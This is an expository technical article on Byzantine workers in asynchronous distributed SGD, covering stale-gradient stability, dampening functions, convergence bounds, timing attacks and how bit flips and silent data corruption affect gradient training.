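# Byzantine workers in asynchronous distributed learning: attackers, stale gradients and bit flips

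## How asynchronous training works and what makes a worker Byzantine

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. One computer, the server, holds the model. The others, the workers, hold the training data. Each worker calculates how the model should change to better fit a piece of its data and sends the result to the server, which updates the model. In asynchronous learning, the server applies each result as soon as it arrives, so fast workers do not have to wait for slow ones.

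Some of the results will be wrong. Someone may have broken into a worker, a memory fault may have altered a number, or a result may have taken so long to arrive that the server has since changed the model many times. Researchers call a worker Byzantine when the server cannot rely on its results, whether the machine is hacked or broken. Bad results are hard to catch because the server often has no training data of its own to check them against.

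### Training with a server and workers

A model such as a neural network is a long list of numbers, written here as a vector w. A loss function F(w) measures how badly the model fits the training data, averaged over all the examples. Its gradient ∇F(w) has one entry per number in the model and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the model the other way:

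wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηg

Here t counts the server's steps, the learning rate η scales the length of each step, and g is the gradient or an estimate of it. Computing the exact gradient would take a pass through all the data at every step, so in practice each worker estimates it from a few examples drawn at random. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The estimates are noisy but right on average.

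With m workers, the obvious way to organise the work is the synchronous loop:

1. The server sends the current model wₜ to all m workers.
2. Each worker computes a gradient at wₜ on examples from its own data.
3. The server waits until all m gradients have arrived.
4. The server averages them, takes one step with the average, and starts again with wₜ₊₁.

The asynchronous loop drops the waiting. Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, set out the standard version:

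1. The server sends the initial model w₀ to all workers, and they start computing.
2. As soon as a gradient arrives from any worker, the server takes a step with that gradient alone.
3. The server sends the new model back to that one worker, which starts on its next gradient at once.
4. The other workers carry on with whatever model they already have, and the server goes back to step 2.

The last point is where the trouble starts. By the time a slow worker reports, the server may have moved on. The delay τ of a gradient is the number of updates the server has made between sending the model to the worker and receiving the gradient back. Suppose worker A needs 2 seconds per gradient, B needs 5 and C needs 7, and sending takes no time:

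| Time | Gradient from | Model the worker used | Model on the server | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | A | w₀ | w₀ | 0 |
| 4 s | A | w₁ | w₁ | 0 |
| 5 s | B | w₀ | w₂ | 2 |
| 6 s | A | w₂ | w₃ | 1 |
| 7 s | C | w₀ | w₄ | 4 |
| 8 s | A | w₄ | w₅ | 1 |

C's gradient is a stale gradient: correct, but for a model that the server replaced four updates ago. Note that delay counts updates and not seconds. Without A and B, C would still take 7 seconds and its gradient would arrive with a delay of 0. (Many servers shrink late gradients before applying them, a practice known as dampening.)

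### Why not wait?

In the synchronous loop, the same three workers would produce their first update at 7 seconds, after A had idled for 5 seconds. By 8 seconds, the asynchronous server has used six gradients and the synchronous server has used three.

Maranjyan (2026), in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data*, points out that even among identical machines, an overheating chip or a network fault can slow one down, and the whole cluster then waits for it. Adding newer processors to an old cluster helps little, because they have to wait for the older ones. The problem is worst in federated learning, in which phones and other personal devices train a shared model while their data stays on the device. A phone may lose its connection or run out of battery halfway through computing a gradient, and a server that waits for every device may then wait forever.

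Still, synchronous training remains the normal way to train large models, and Begunov and Tyurin (2026), in *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?*, give a theoretical reason why it does so well. They analyse a server that waits only for the first k of its m workers and discards the rest. If each worker takes a fixed time per gradient and k is well chosen, this method is at most on the order of log(m + 1) times slower than the best possible one. In a small image-classification experiment, where the workers' times were random but equal on average, even the plain synchronous loop was at most 1.45 times slower than the asynchronous one.

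Their argument relies on every worker drawing from the same data, since only then can the server safely ignore the slow ones. A data centre can arrange this, but a network of phones cannot, because a slow phone may hold data that no other device has. Begunov and Tyurin accept that asynchrony may be necessary there, although the server must still hear from every worker eventually. So the case for asynchronous training is strongest in networks of machines that the server's owner does not control, which Yang and Li also single out as the networks where malicious workers are a realistic worry.

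### Loyal and Byzantine workers

Yang and Li define a Byzantine worker by looking only at the receiving end. At step t the server receives one gradient gₜ from one worker, and

- gₜ = ∇f(wₛ; z) for some s ≤ t, if the worker is loyal at step t;
- gₜ = \*, if the worker is Byzantine at step t.

Here wₛ is the model the server last sent to that worker, z is a random example from the worker's own data, and f(wₛ; z) is the loss on that example. The delay is τ = t − s. The asterisk stands for any value. A worker counts as loyal only if it finishes its task without a fault and the server receives the gradient as the worker sent it. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) still uses this definition, including the asterisk.

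The definition applies regardless of why a value is wrong. If a communication line corrupts one number from a healthy worker, that worker is Byzantine for that step, and loyal again at the next if the line recovers. The asterisk can also stand for the correct value. Someone who controls a worker may have it send good gradients for weeks, so a clean record is weak evidence that a worker is loyal.

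Lateness alone does not make a worker Byzantine, because s may be arbitrarily far in the past. However, Yang and Li's convergence theorems fix a maximum delay and hold only if the Byzantine workers and the workers that exceed this delay together number at most r. A phone that is merely very slow is loyal by definition, but it still reduces the number of Byzantine workers the theorems allow.

Counting workers may also be the wrong way to measure the threat. In the timeline above, A sent four of the six gradients, so if A were Byzantine, one worker in three would supply two-thirds of the updates. Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, therefore count Byzantine updates and assume that they make up less than half of the total at every point in training. Otsuka and colleagues object that this assumes away the main difficulty, since a malicious worker can raise its share by sending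 more often. The objection seems right for attackers, but the assumption is milder for accidental faults, because there is no particular reason to expect a machine with a faulty chip to send faster than the rest.

### Where the word comes from

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes divisions of a Byzantine army camped around an enemy city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, but some are traitors, who may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. The loyal generals stand for working processors and the traitors for faulty ones. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The same researchers had already published this result, without the story, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), and Lamport later wrote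 that the main purpose of the 1982 paper was to give the problem its new name.

Machine learning took only one assumption from the Byzantine generals problem, that a faulty part may do anything at all. In the original problem, a traitor can send different messages to different generals, and a solution makes every loyal general act on the same message. As Lamport and colleagues note, a solution doesn't stop a faulty input from being meaningless. A training server is a single recipient, so its problem is meaningless inputs rather than disagreement.

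The 1982 paper already grouped accidents with malice. It uses "loyal" to mean nonfaulty, and when messages carry no signatures, a broken line between two processors is indistinguishable from a broken processor. The paper separates random malfunction from "malicious intelligence" only when it discusses how to sign messages. A simple signature scheme is enough against random faults, which will almost never produce a valid signature by luck, but stopping a person from forging one is a cryptography problem.

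For training, Yang and Li give bit flips as their typical accident: a 0 turns into a 1, or the reverse, in a worker's memory or on the way to the server. Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, a survey, add software errors, errors of computation and network problems that spread wrong data, as well as deliberate adversaries. Sorted by intent, and checked against Yang and Li's definition, the main cases look like this:

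| Cause | Intent | What the server receives | Status of the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in memory or in transit | Accident | An altered gradient | Byzantine |
| Bug in the code that computes gradients | Accident | A wrong gradient, perhaps at every step | Byzantine |
| Slow machine or slow link | Accident | A correct gradient for an older model | Loyal |
| Crash, flat battery, lost connection | Accident | Nothing | Neither; the definition covers only workers that send something |
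| Intruder or dishonest owner who chooses the gradient | Malice | Whatever that person wants | Byzantine |
| False labels in the data of a worker that runs the correct code | Either | A correct gradient on bad data | Loyal, read literally |

Sources disagree on the last row, as Bouhata and colleagues treat a participant who trains on false labels as Byzantine. The crash row shows an advantage of asynchrony, because a crashed worker stops the synchronous loop at step 3, while the asynchronous server continues without it.

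### What one gradient does to the loss

Whatever the cause, the server ends up applying some vector g to the model. To say what this does to the loss, one has to assume something about the loss, and the usual assumption is that it is L-smooth:

‖∇F(w) − ∇F(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′

The bars ‖·‖ denote the length of a vector. In words, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, so the loss surface has no sudden bends.

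Now take a step from w to w − ηg. If the gradient stayed the same all the way, the loss would change by exactly −η⟨∇F(w), g⟩. Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. The gradient does not stay the same, but after a fraction u of the step it has changed by at most Luη‖g‖. Multiplying this by the length of the step, η‖g‖, and adding up over u from 0 to 1 gives a total error of at most (Lη²/2)‖g‖². Hence the one-step bound:

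F(w − ηg) ≤ F(w) − η⟨∇F(w), g⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g‖²

Yang and Li begin their main convergence proof with this inequality. The middle term is the gain from moving in a useful direction. The last term is a penalty for moving far, and it grows with the square of the length of g. By the same argument, subtracting the last term instead of adding it gives a lower limit on the new loss.

Some numbers help. Take L = 1, η = 0.1 and a true gradient of length 1, and let "sideways" mean at right angles to the true gradient:

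| Gradient the server applies | ⟨∇F(w), g⟩ | ‖g‖² | Change in the loss lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true gradient | 1 | 1 | −0.105 and −0.095 |
| The true gradient plus a sideways error of length 4 | 1 | 17 | −0.185 and −0.015 |
| The true gradient plus a sideways error of length 10 | 1 | 101 | −0.605 and +0.405 |
| The true gradient with its sign reversed | −1 | 1 | +0.095 and +0.105 |

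Sideways errors leave the inner product positive and only make g longer. As they grow, the guaranteed fall in the loss shrinks from 0.095 to 0.015 and then disappears. A smaller learning rate restores it, because the bound guarantees a fall whenever η is below 2⟨∇F(w), g⟩/(L‖g‖²). For the error of length 10, this means lowering η from 0.1 to below about 0.02, so training still works, but slowly.

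A negative inner product is worse because no learning rate η can fix it. When η is small enough, the step is certain to raise the loss, and reducing η further only makes each increase smaller. Enough gradients of this kind will keep raising the loss for as long as the server applies them.

A gradient's length also matters when it points in the right direction. With the same numbers, a gradient that points exactly the right way but is ten times too long would lower the loss by at least 0.5, more than the correct gradient does. If it is twenty times too long, the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall.

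The bound describes a single step, and on a single step even an honest worker can move the model uphill, because it computes its gradient from only a few examples. Ordinary SGD still works because honest gradients are right on average. If all workers draw from the same data, an honest gradient with no delay has an expected inner product with ∇F(w) of ‖∇F(w)‖², which is never negative, and its noise only adds to the last term of the bound. A late gradient is also right on average, but for the older model wₛ, so its expected inner product with the current gradient can shrink or even turn negative, depending on how far the server has moved the model since.

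## How late gradients slow or destabilise training

### How wrong a late gradient can be

A stale gradient is the right answer for an old model, so its error depends on how far the server has moved the model since. Suppose a worker computed its gradient on wₛ and the gradient arrives at step t, with delay τ = t − s. Smoothness limits the gap between the old gradient and the current one:

‖∇F(wₜ) − ∇F(wₛ)‖ ≤ L‖wₜ − wₛ‖

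In between, the server took τ steps, and each moved the model by η times the length of the gradient applied. If none of those gradients was longer than some number G, the model moved at most ητG, and so

staleness error ≤ LητG

*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses the square of this bound in its convergence proof. The bound limits the error in the average late gradient. Sampling only a few examples adds noise to this error, as it does for a worker that is on time.

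With the values from the one-step table above (L = 1, η = 0.1 and gradients of length 1), a delay of 4 causes an error of at most 0.4, so the late gradient's expected inner product with the true gradient is at least 0.6. At a delay of 10, the error can be as long as the true gradient, so the expected inner product is no longer guaranteed to be positive. This worst case assumes that all ten steps went in the same direction, and the model moves less if they partly cancel.

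G covers every gradient the server applied during the wait, including any from Byzantine workers. One corrupted gradient of length 1,000 moves the model a long way, so gradients that loyal workers are still computing or sending may be badly out of date when they arrive, even if those workers are punctual.

### A constant delay on the simplest loss

The bound limits a single error but does not tell us what happens when errors feed on each other. For that, take a model with one number w and the loss F(w) = w²/2. The minimum is at 0, the gradient at w is w itself, and L = 1. If every gradient arrives with the same delay τ and there is no noise, the server computes

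w(t+1) = w(t) − η·w(t−τ)

Without delay, each step multiplies w by 1 − η, so the model converges for any η between 0 and 2. With delay, look for solutions of the form w(t) = zᵗ, which requires

z^(τ+1) − z^τ + η = 0

The model settles at 0 from every starting point only if all roots z of this equation, which may be complex, have size below 1. For tiny η they do: one root lies near 1 − η and the others near 0. As η grows, a pair of roots eventually reaches size 1, at some angle θ. Rewriting the equation as z^τ(z − 1) = −η and comparing sizes gives η = 2 sin(θ/2). Comparing angles gives θ = π/(2τ+1) for the first pair to get there. Training is therefore stable only for

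η < 2 sin(π/(4τ+2)) = 2 cos(τπ/(2τ+1))

The sine form of the learning-rate limit comes from *At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2019). The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 for a delay of 1 and about 0.15 for a delay of 10. For a long delay τ, it is close to π/(2τ+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the usable learning rate. The limit is also inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss.

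Here is what happens at delay 10 when the model starts at w = 1, with η = 0.5 and with η divided by 1 + τ = 11:

| Step | w with η = 0.5 | w with η = 0.5/11 ≈ 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | −4.5 | 0.50 |
| 13 | −4.75 | 0.42 |
| 29 | 18.75 | 0.03 |
| 46 | −75.9 | −0.03 |

In the middle column, the server applies eleven gradients computed at w = 1 and overshoots the minimum before it receives any gradient computed after the overshoot. The correcting gradients also arrive late, so each swing is about four times as large as the last. Without delay, η = 0.5 would halve the error at every step.

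Dividing the learning rate by 1 + τ restores stability at every delay if the original rate was below π/2, about 1.57. With an original rate between 1.57 and 2, training is stable without delay but can still diverge after the division if the delay is long.

A little staleness can speed up training at a small learning rate, but I would not call this a gain, since without delay the server could have used η = 1 and reached the minimum in one step. After 22 steps at the smaller learning rate, the delayed model is at 0.14, while an undelayed model would be at 0.36, because the older gradients are larger and move the model further. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024), which analyses the same loss in continuous time, also finds that slight staleness speeds up training.

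Real losses curve differently in different directions, and on such losses delay slows even stable training. According to *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018), on convex quadratic losses without noise, a server with constant delay τ does no better than one that takes a single step and then waits τ rounds for the next gradient.

Giladi and colleagues tested whether the limit also holds for neural networks. They trained VGG-11, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small pictures for 10,000 epochs without delay, until it settled in a minimum. Then they introduced a delay, changed the learning rate and checked whether the model left that minimum. The largest learning rate at which it stayed was inversely proportional to the delay, as the formula predicts. In their analysis, ordinary momentum, which adds a share of earlier steps to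 each new one, lowers the limit further, and they advise turning momentum off when delays are long. *DREAM* (2026) derives a stability threshold for a momentum method meant to withstand delay.

### Shrinking gradients according to their delay

A lower learning rate for everyone slows the punctual workers as well. The server can instead multiply each gradient by a factor Λ(τ) that depends on that gradient's own delay:

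wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηΛ(τ)g

Λ is the dampening function. It equals 1 at τ = 0 and falls as τ grows. The usual choices are 1/(1+τ), the division from the example above, and an exponential such as e^(−0.2τ). They treat the same delays quite differently:

| Delay | 1/(1+τ) | e^(−0.2τ) | e^(−0.5τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |

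Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, tested all three in Kardam, a method that combines dampening with filters against Byzantine workers. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with 10 workers, a learning rate of 0.0015, and no attackers or corrupted gradients. The delays followed a bell curve with mean 12 and standard deviation 4.

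Asynchronous SGD without dampening diverged. Synchronous SGD, which has no delay, converged fastest. Among the runs that dampened gradients according to their delay τ, e^(−0.2τ) beat 1/(1+τ), and e^(−0.5τ) was slow because it gave most gradients almost no weight. With longer delays, 1/(1+τ) beat e^(−0.2τ), whose weights had become tiny. The right function therefore depends on the expected delays.

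The quadratic example offers a plausible explanation for why the undampened run failed. At a learning rate of 0.0015 and no delay, training is stable wherever the curvature is below about 1,330. A constant delay of 12 lowers that limit to about 84. Damaskinos and colleagues did not report the curvature of their network, so the explanation cannot be confirmed from their results.

Late gradients usually slow training rather than make it diverge. In *Toward Understanding the Impact of Staleness in Distributed Machine Learning*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2018) simulated delays on six kinds of model and found that most runs still reached the target quality, only later. The worst cases needed up to six times as many batches of data. Deeper networks suffered more than shallow ones. In a comparison of optimisers, plain SGD needed less than twice the work even at the longest delays, while Adam and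 RMSProp did much worse, and RMSProp sometimes never reached the target. Adding workers also increased the slowdown. In a recommender-system task with the same maximum delay, it was about 3.4 times with 4 workers and 8.2 times with 8.

Dampening can suppress useful data from slow workers. Under e^(−0.5τ), a phone whose gradients always arrive 12 updates late gets 0.25% of the weight per gradient that an on-time worker gets. If the phone holds data that no other worker has, the model will barely learn from that data. In Kardam, each worker declares which model version it used, so a malicious worker could understate its delay. The server should therefore keep its own record of which version it sent to each worker.

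### What theory guarantees when delays are arbitrary

For years the guarantees for asynchronous SGD got worse with the longest delay in the whole run. *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two workers, one needing a microsecond per gradient and the other a second. The slow worker's delay is a million updates, so the old bounds degrade by a factor of a million, although 99.9999% of the updates have no delay. The longest delay can also far exceed the average in real systems. *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization* (2021) cites a system with 40 workers where the longest delay was 1,200 and the average was 40.

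The average delay cannot exceed m − 1, where m is the number of workers, however slow the slowest machine is. Each update adds one to the delay of every gradient still under way, and there are at most m − 1 of those, so over T updates the delays add up to at most (m − 1)T. In the three-worker timeline of the previous section, the longest delay was 4 and the average 1.3.

Mishchenko and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing the real model with an imaginary one that receives each gradient as soon as a worker starts on it. The two differ only by the gradients still under way, which are m − 1 at most, so the delays themselves drop out of the comparison. The loss of a neural network can have many valleys, so the result concerns the length of the gradient, which is zero at the bottom of any of them. After T updates,

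average of ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ c·(mLΔ/T + √(LΔσ²/T))

Here c is a fixed number, Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and σ² is the variance of the sampling noise. Strictly, the average is an expectation over a randomly chosen step. The learning rate for a gradient with delay τ is the smallest of 1/(4L(1+τ)), 1/(2mL) and √(Δ/(TLσ²)). The first term is the 1/(1+τ) dampening again, but it takes effect only for delays beyond about m/2, and shorter delays need no correction.

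Asynchrony affects only the first term of the bound, which shrinks faster than the second. Once T is well above m²LΔ/σ², the second term, which comes from noise, dominates, and it is the same as for SGD without delays. *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* (2022) also replaces the longest delay, in its case with the number of gradients being computed at once.

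The best current method is blunter than dampening. Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik (2025), in *Ringmaster ASGD*, have the server throw away every gradient whose delay is R or more, and send the worker the newest model. *Birch SGD* (2025) gives the number of updates needed to bring the average of ‖∇F(w)‖² down to a target ε, which is of the order of

R·LΔ/ε + σ²LΔ/ε², with R = max(1, σ²/ε) rounded up

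With this R the first term is never much larger than the second unless the noise is tiny, and the total matches SGD on a single machine with no delay. What matters in practice is time, and here Maranjyan and colleagues reach the lower limit that Tyurin and Richtárik had proved in 2023 for any method of this kind:

time ≈ the minimum over k of hₖ·(LΔ/ε)·(1 + σ²/(kε))

hₖ is the harmonic mean of the seconds per gradient of the k fastest workers. The formula amounts to choosing the best team, although the server never has to know who is fast. For workers A, B and C, which need 2, 5 and 7 seconds, the time in units of LΔ/ε is:

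| Noise σ²/ε | Threshold R | A alone | A and B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | 17.1 | 15.4 |

With little noise, A's gradients are good enough by themselves, and the server does best to discard all late gradients. With a lot of noise, the server needs many gradients and has to take small steps anyway, which keeps the staleness error small and makes late gradients useful. A worker that never finishes does no harm, because the minimum leaves it out.

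These optimal rates hold when all workers draw from the same data. When their data differ, discarding late gradients may discard the only examples of some kind, a problem Begunov and Tyurin also raised about ignoring slow workers. Mishchenko and colleagues keep every gradient, but their bound for unequal data gains an extra term that more training does not remove. This term, ζ², is the largest squared gap between one worker's average gradient and the overall one. The 2022 *Sharper Convergence Guarantees* paper removes it by assigning models to workers at random. Each worker then does an equal share of the work, so the slowest one again limits the speed of training.

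### Is a late worker a Byzantine worker?

Designers of defences disagree on whether lateness counts as Byzantine behaviour. Damaskinos and colleagues list "a stale local view of a model" among its causes, alongside crashes, software bugs and attacks. But their mathematical model allows honest workers to be arbitrarily late, and one of their diagrams shows an honest but stale worker separately from a Byzantine one. Their defence, Kardam, dampens late gradients and uses its filters only on suspicious ones, although the filters can also reject honest workers that are unusually slow or fast.

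Yang and Li set a maximum delay, τ_max, and count workers that exceed it toward r, along with the Byzantine workers. Raising τ_max leaves more of r for Byzantine workers but weakens the guarantee. The main delay term in their bound shrinks like τ_max/√T, compared with τ_max/T for ordinary asynchronous SGD, and they leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap. Their delays are not directly comparable with Kardam's because their server waits for several gradients before each update, so it makes fewer updates in the same time.

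Xie and colleagues set no limit on worker delay in Zeno++. Their server computes its own gradient on a small trusted dataset and accepts a worker's gradient, however old, if the two point in sufficiently similar directions. The server refreshes its own gradient only every so often, so their proof bounds the delay of that gradient instead of the worker's. Longer worker delays still slowed training in their tests.

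I think Yang and Li's accounting describes late workers too harshly, but it is understandable as a proof technique. The server can measure a delay, and the error from that delay has a known limit that a smaller step size reduces. The server has no such measurement or limit for a Byzantine gradient. However, a server without data can only judge gradients by comparing them with each other, and a gradient that is late enough may differ from the rest as much as a corrupted one does.

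Lateness can also be deliberate, and the theory for arbitrary delays does not fully cover this. Mishchenko and colleagues assume that delays are independent of the random examples behind each gradient. They note that this can fail without an attacker, for instance when longer inputs take longer to process. It also fails when an attacker looks at a gradient before deciding when to send it. Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018), in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, study an opponent who controls only the timing. In their example, the loss is w²/2 and two processes both compute a gradient at the starting point w = 1. The opponent holds one process back while the other takes τ ordinary steps, then releases the old gradient.

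With η = 0.1 and τ = 50, the ordinary steps bring w down to 0.005, and the old gradient then moves it to −0.095, about 18 times further from the minimum. If the opponent keeps doing this, training slows by a factor proportional to τ as long as the learning rate stays fixed. Every gradient in this attack is correct, so the worker that sends the late one is loyal under Yang and Li's definition. If the server divides the late gradient by 1 + τ = 51, w ends at 0.003, so the attack does no harm.

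## What bit flips and other hardware errors do to a gradient

The error in a late gradient is at most LητG, and a lower learning rate reduces it, but a hardware error has no such limit. One wrong bit may change a gradient entry by a billionth or turn it into a number with 37 digits, and often neither the worker nor the server detects it. Engineers call these undetected errors silent data corruption.

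### Where corruption enters

A number can be corrupted in memory, in transit over the network or during computation. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, and the most common kind repairs one flipped bit and detects two. Network hardware runs similar checks on what it transmits. Arithmetic has much less protection. If a defective circuit returns the wrong product, the memory stores it with valid check bits, so the memory's checks don't detect the error.

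Most of the faults that operators have traced are in the arithmetic. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines eight faulty machines from ByteDance's language-model training clusters. Seven had arithmetic faults. In the eighth, one bit changed after the chip saved a number and before it read the number back, and the error-correcting memory did not report an error. The study found no corruption from the network. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs, the chips that do the training arithmetic, also from ByteDance, and rules out memory as a source of the errors. So the accident that Yang and Li treat as typical, a bit that flips in memory or on the way to the server, seems to be rarer than an arithmetic fault, at least in data centres. Neither study covers phones or home computers, many of which have no error-correcting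 memory.

The defects are often intermittent. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the computation that had exposed each GPU's defect, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Some chips failed only on inputs in a certain range of values. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, but 40% appeared only after about a year of use. A worker can therefore work correctly for a year and then be Byzantine on a few scattered steps.

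### One flipped bit in the number 0.01

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has three fields: a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that spell a whole number e from 0 to 255, and 23 fraction bits that spell a fraction f between 0 and 1. Its value is

(−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2^(e−127)

For 0.01, s is 0, f is about 0.28 and e is 120, because 1.28 × 2⁻⁷ = 0.01. In binary, 120 is 01111000. The code e = 255 is reserved for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined operations such as 0/0. (Very small numbers, with e = 0, follow a slightly different rule.)

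| Bit that flips | 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 |
| Highest exponent bit, worth 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 5.4 × 10⁻²² |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 0.00004 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.16 |
| Lowest exponent bit, worth 1 | 0.02 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.014 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01, changed by about 10⁻⁹ |

Flipping an exponent bit with place value n multiplies the number by 2ⁿ if the bit was 0 and divides it by 2ⁿ if it was 1. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training. Bfloat16 has the same sign and exponent fields as the standard 32-bit format but only seven fraction bits.

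A 32-bit float with magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, and flipping any other single bit leaves its magnitude below 2. Nearly all gradient entries are this small, so only one of the 32 bits can make an entry extremely large when flipped.

### What the flip does to one training step

Suppose that L = 1, η = 0.1 and the true gradient has length 1, as before, and that the worker's gradient is exact except for one entry of 0.01, in which one bit has flipped. The fall in the loss guaranteed by the one-step bound is still 0.095 to three decimal places for every flip in the table except that of the highest exponent bit. These flips, including the sign flip, are harmless because one small entry contributes almost nothing to the inner product.

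The flips that slow training happen in smaller entries. An entry of 0.00002 has a 0 in the exponent bit worth 16, so flipping that bit multiplies the entry by 65,536 and gives 1.3. The guaranteed fall in the loss then drops to 0.086. The same error does more harm later in training, when the true gradient is shorter. If the true gradient has length 0.1, the loss is guaranteed to fall only if η is below about 0.012. One such step does little harm, but a defective chip may cause many.

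Flipping the highest exponent bit of a gradient entry can ruin the model in one step. One model parameter moves by 3.4 × 10³⁵, and the bound allows the loss to rise by about 6 × 10⁷⁰. Lowering the learning rate η does not fix this, because η would have to be below 10⁻³⁸.

This applies to plain SGD, but most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each gradient entry's step by a running measure of that entry's recent size. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that a single corrupted gradient could make this measure infinite. Every later step for the affected entries was zero, so training froze instead of diverging.

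A bit flip in the stored model can be just as damaging. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which is mainly about flips that attackers induce, traced some collapses of a small language model under random flips to a single bit.

### How often it happens

Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two, and Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. The most detailed count comes from Lei and colleagues at ByteDance, whose detection system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta's figures imply one per 3.5 million, but Meta counted only incidents that stopped the job. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents showed up as training failures.

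At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Yang and Li's experiments used 30 workers, and a system of that size with one GPU per worker would have an incident about every seven years. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since Lei and colleagues ran some of their checks on only a sample of the computations. ByteDance also screens its GPUs before use, which may not be possible with phones or borrowed computers.

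### What faulty machines do to training

The best evidence on real gradients comes from Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy machine. At each step, they reset the faulty machine's model to match the healthy machine's, so any difference between the two gradients came from that step alone. The largest difference was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient, and on 12 of the 15 machines the difference never exceeded 2%.

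Under the one-step bound, an error of 5.1% in the worst possible direction lowers the guaranteed fall only slightly, from 0.095 to 0.090. When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the training loss on the faulty machines looked the same as on the healthy one, although the weights drifted apart. Most of the models they fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) on faulty machines were about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine, so the drift need not mean a worse model.

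The exception was a question-answering task on which the loss spiked on three machines. Two recovered, but on the third the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model had an accuracy of 0%, compared with 91% on the healthy machine. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, also found that the damage depends heavily on how stable training is.

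Real faults are rare and hard to repeat, so other researchers inject artificial ones. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models in bfloat16. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had no noticeable effect. Flips in the upper exponent bits raised the loss or produced NaN. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did much more harm than errors in the forward pass, which computes the loss. They also varied how often a fault struck one operation in a model with 60 million parameters:

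| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied permanent defects. They simulated faults in the circuit design of an NVIDIA GPU, recorded the error patterns and replayed them in 7,664 training runs of GPT-2, an early language model. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. Depending on the number format, 57–76% of runs ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) within 1% of normal. Faults in up to 1% of steps did not measurably worsen perplexity.

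With a fault at every step in FP16, another 16-bit format, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs had perplexities above 192. Some models with near-normal perplexity did worse on language tests.

Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the final weight gradients mattered least, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs divides the error by 16. An asynchronous server does not average, so it gets this protection only with a correspondingly smaller learning rate.

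### What the usual protections miss

A message checksum is a short number that the sender computes from the bits of a message and the receiver recomputes to check for a match. It detects damage in transit but not a wrong gradient from a defective chip, because the worker computes a valid checksum for the wrong numbers.

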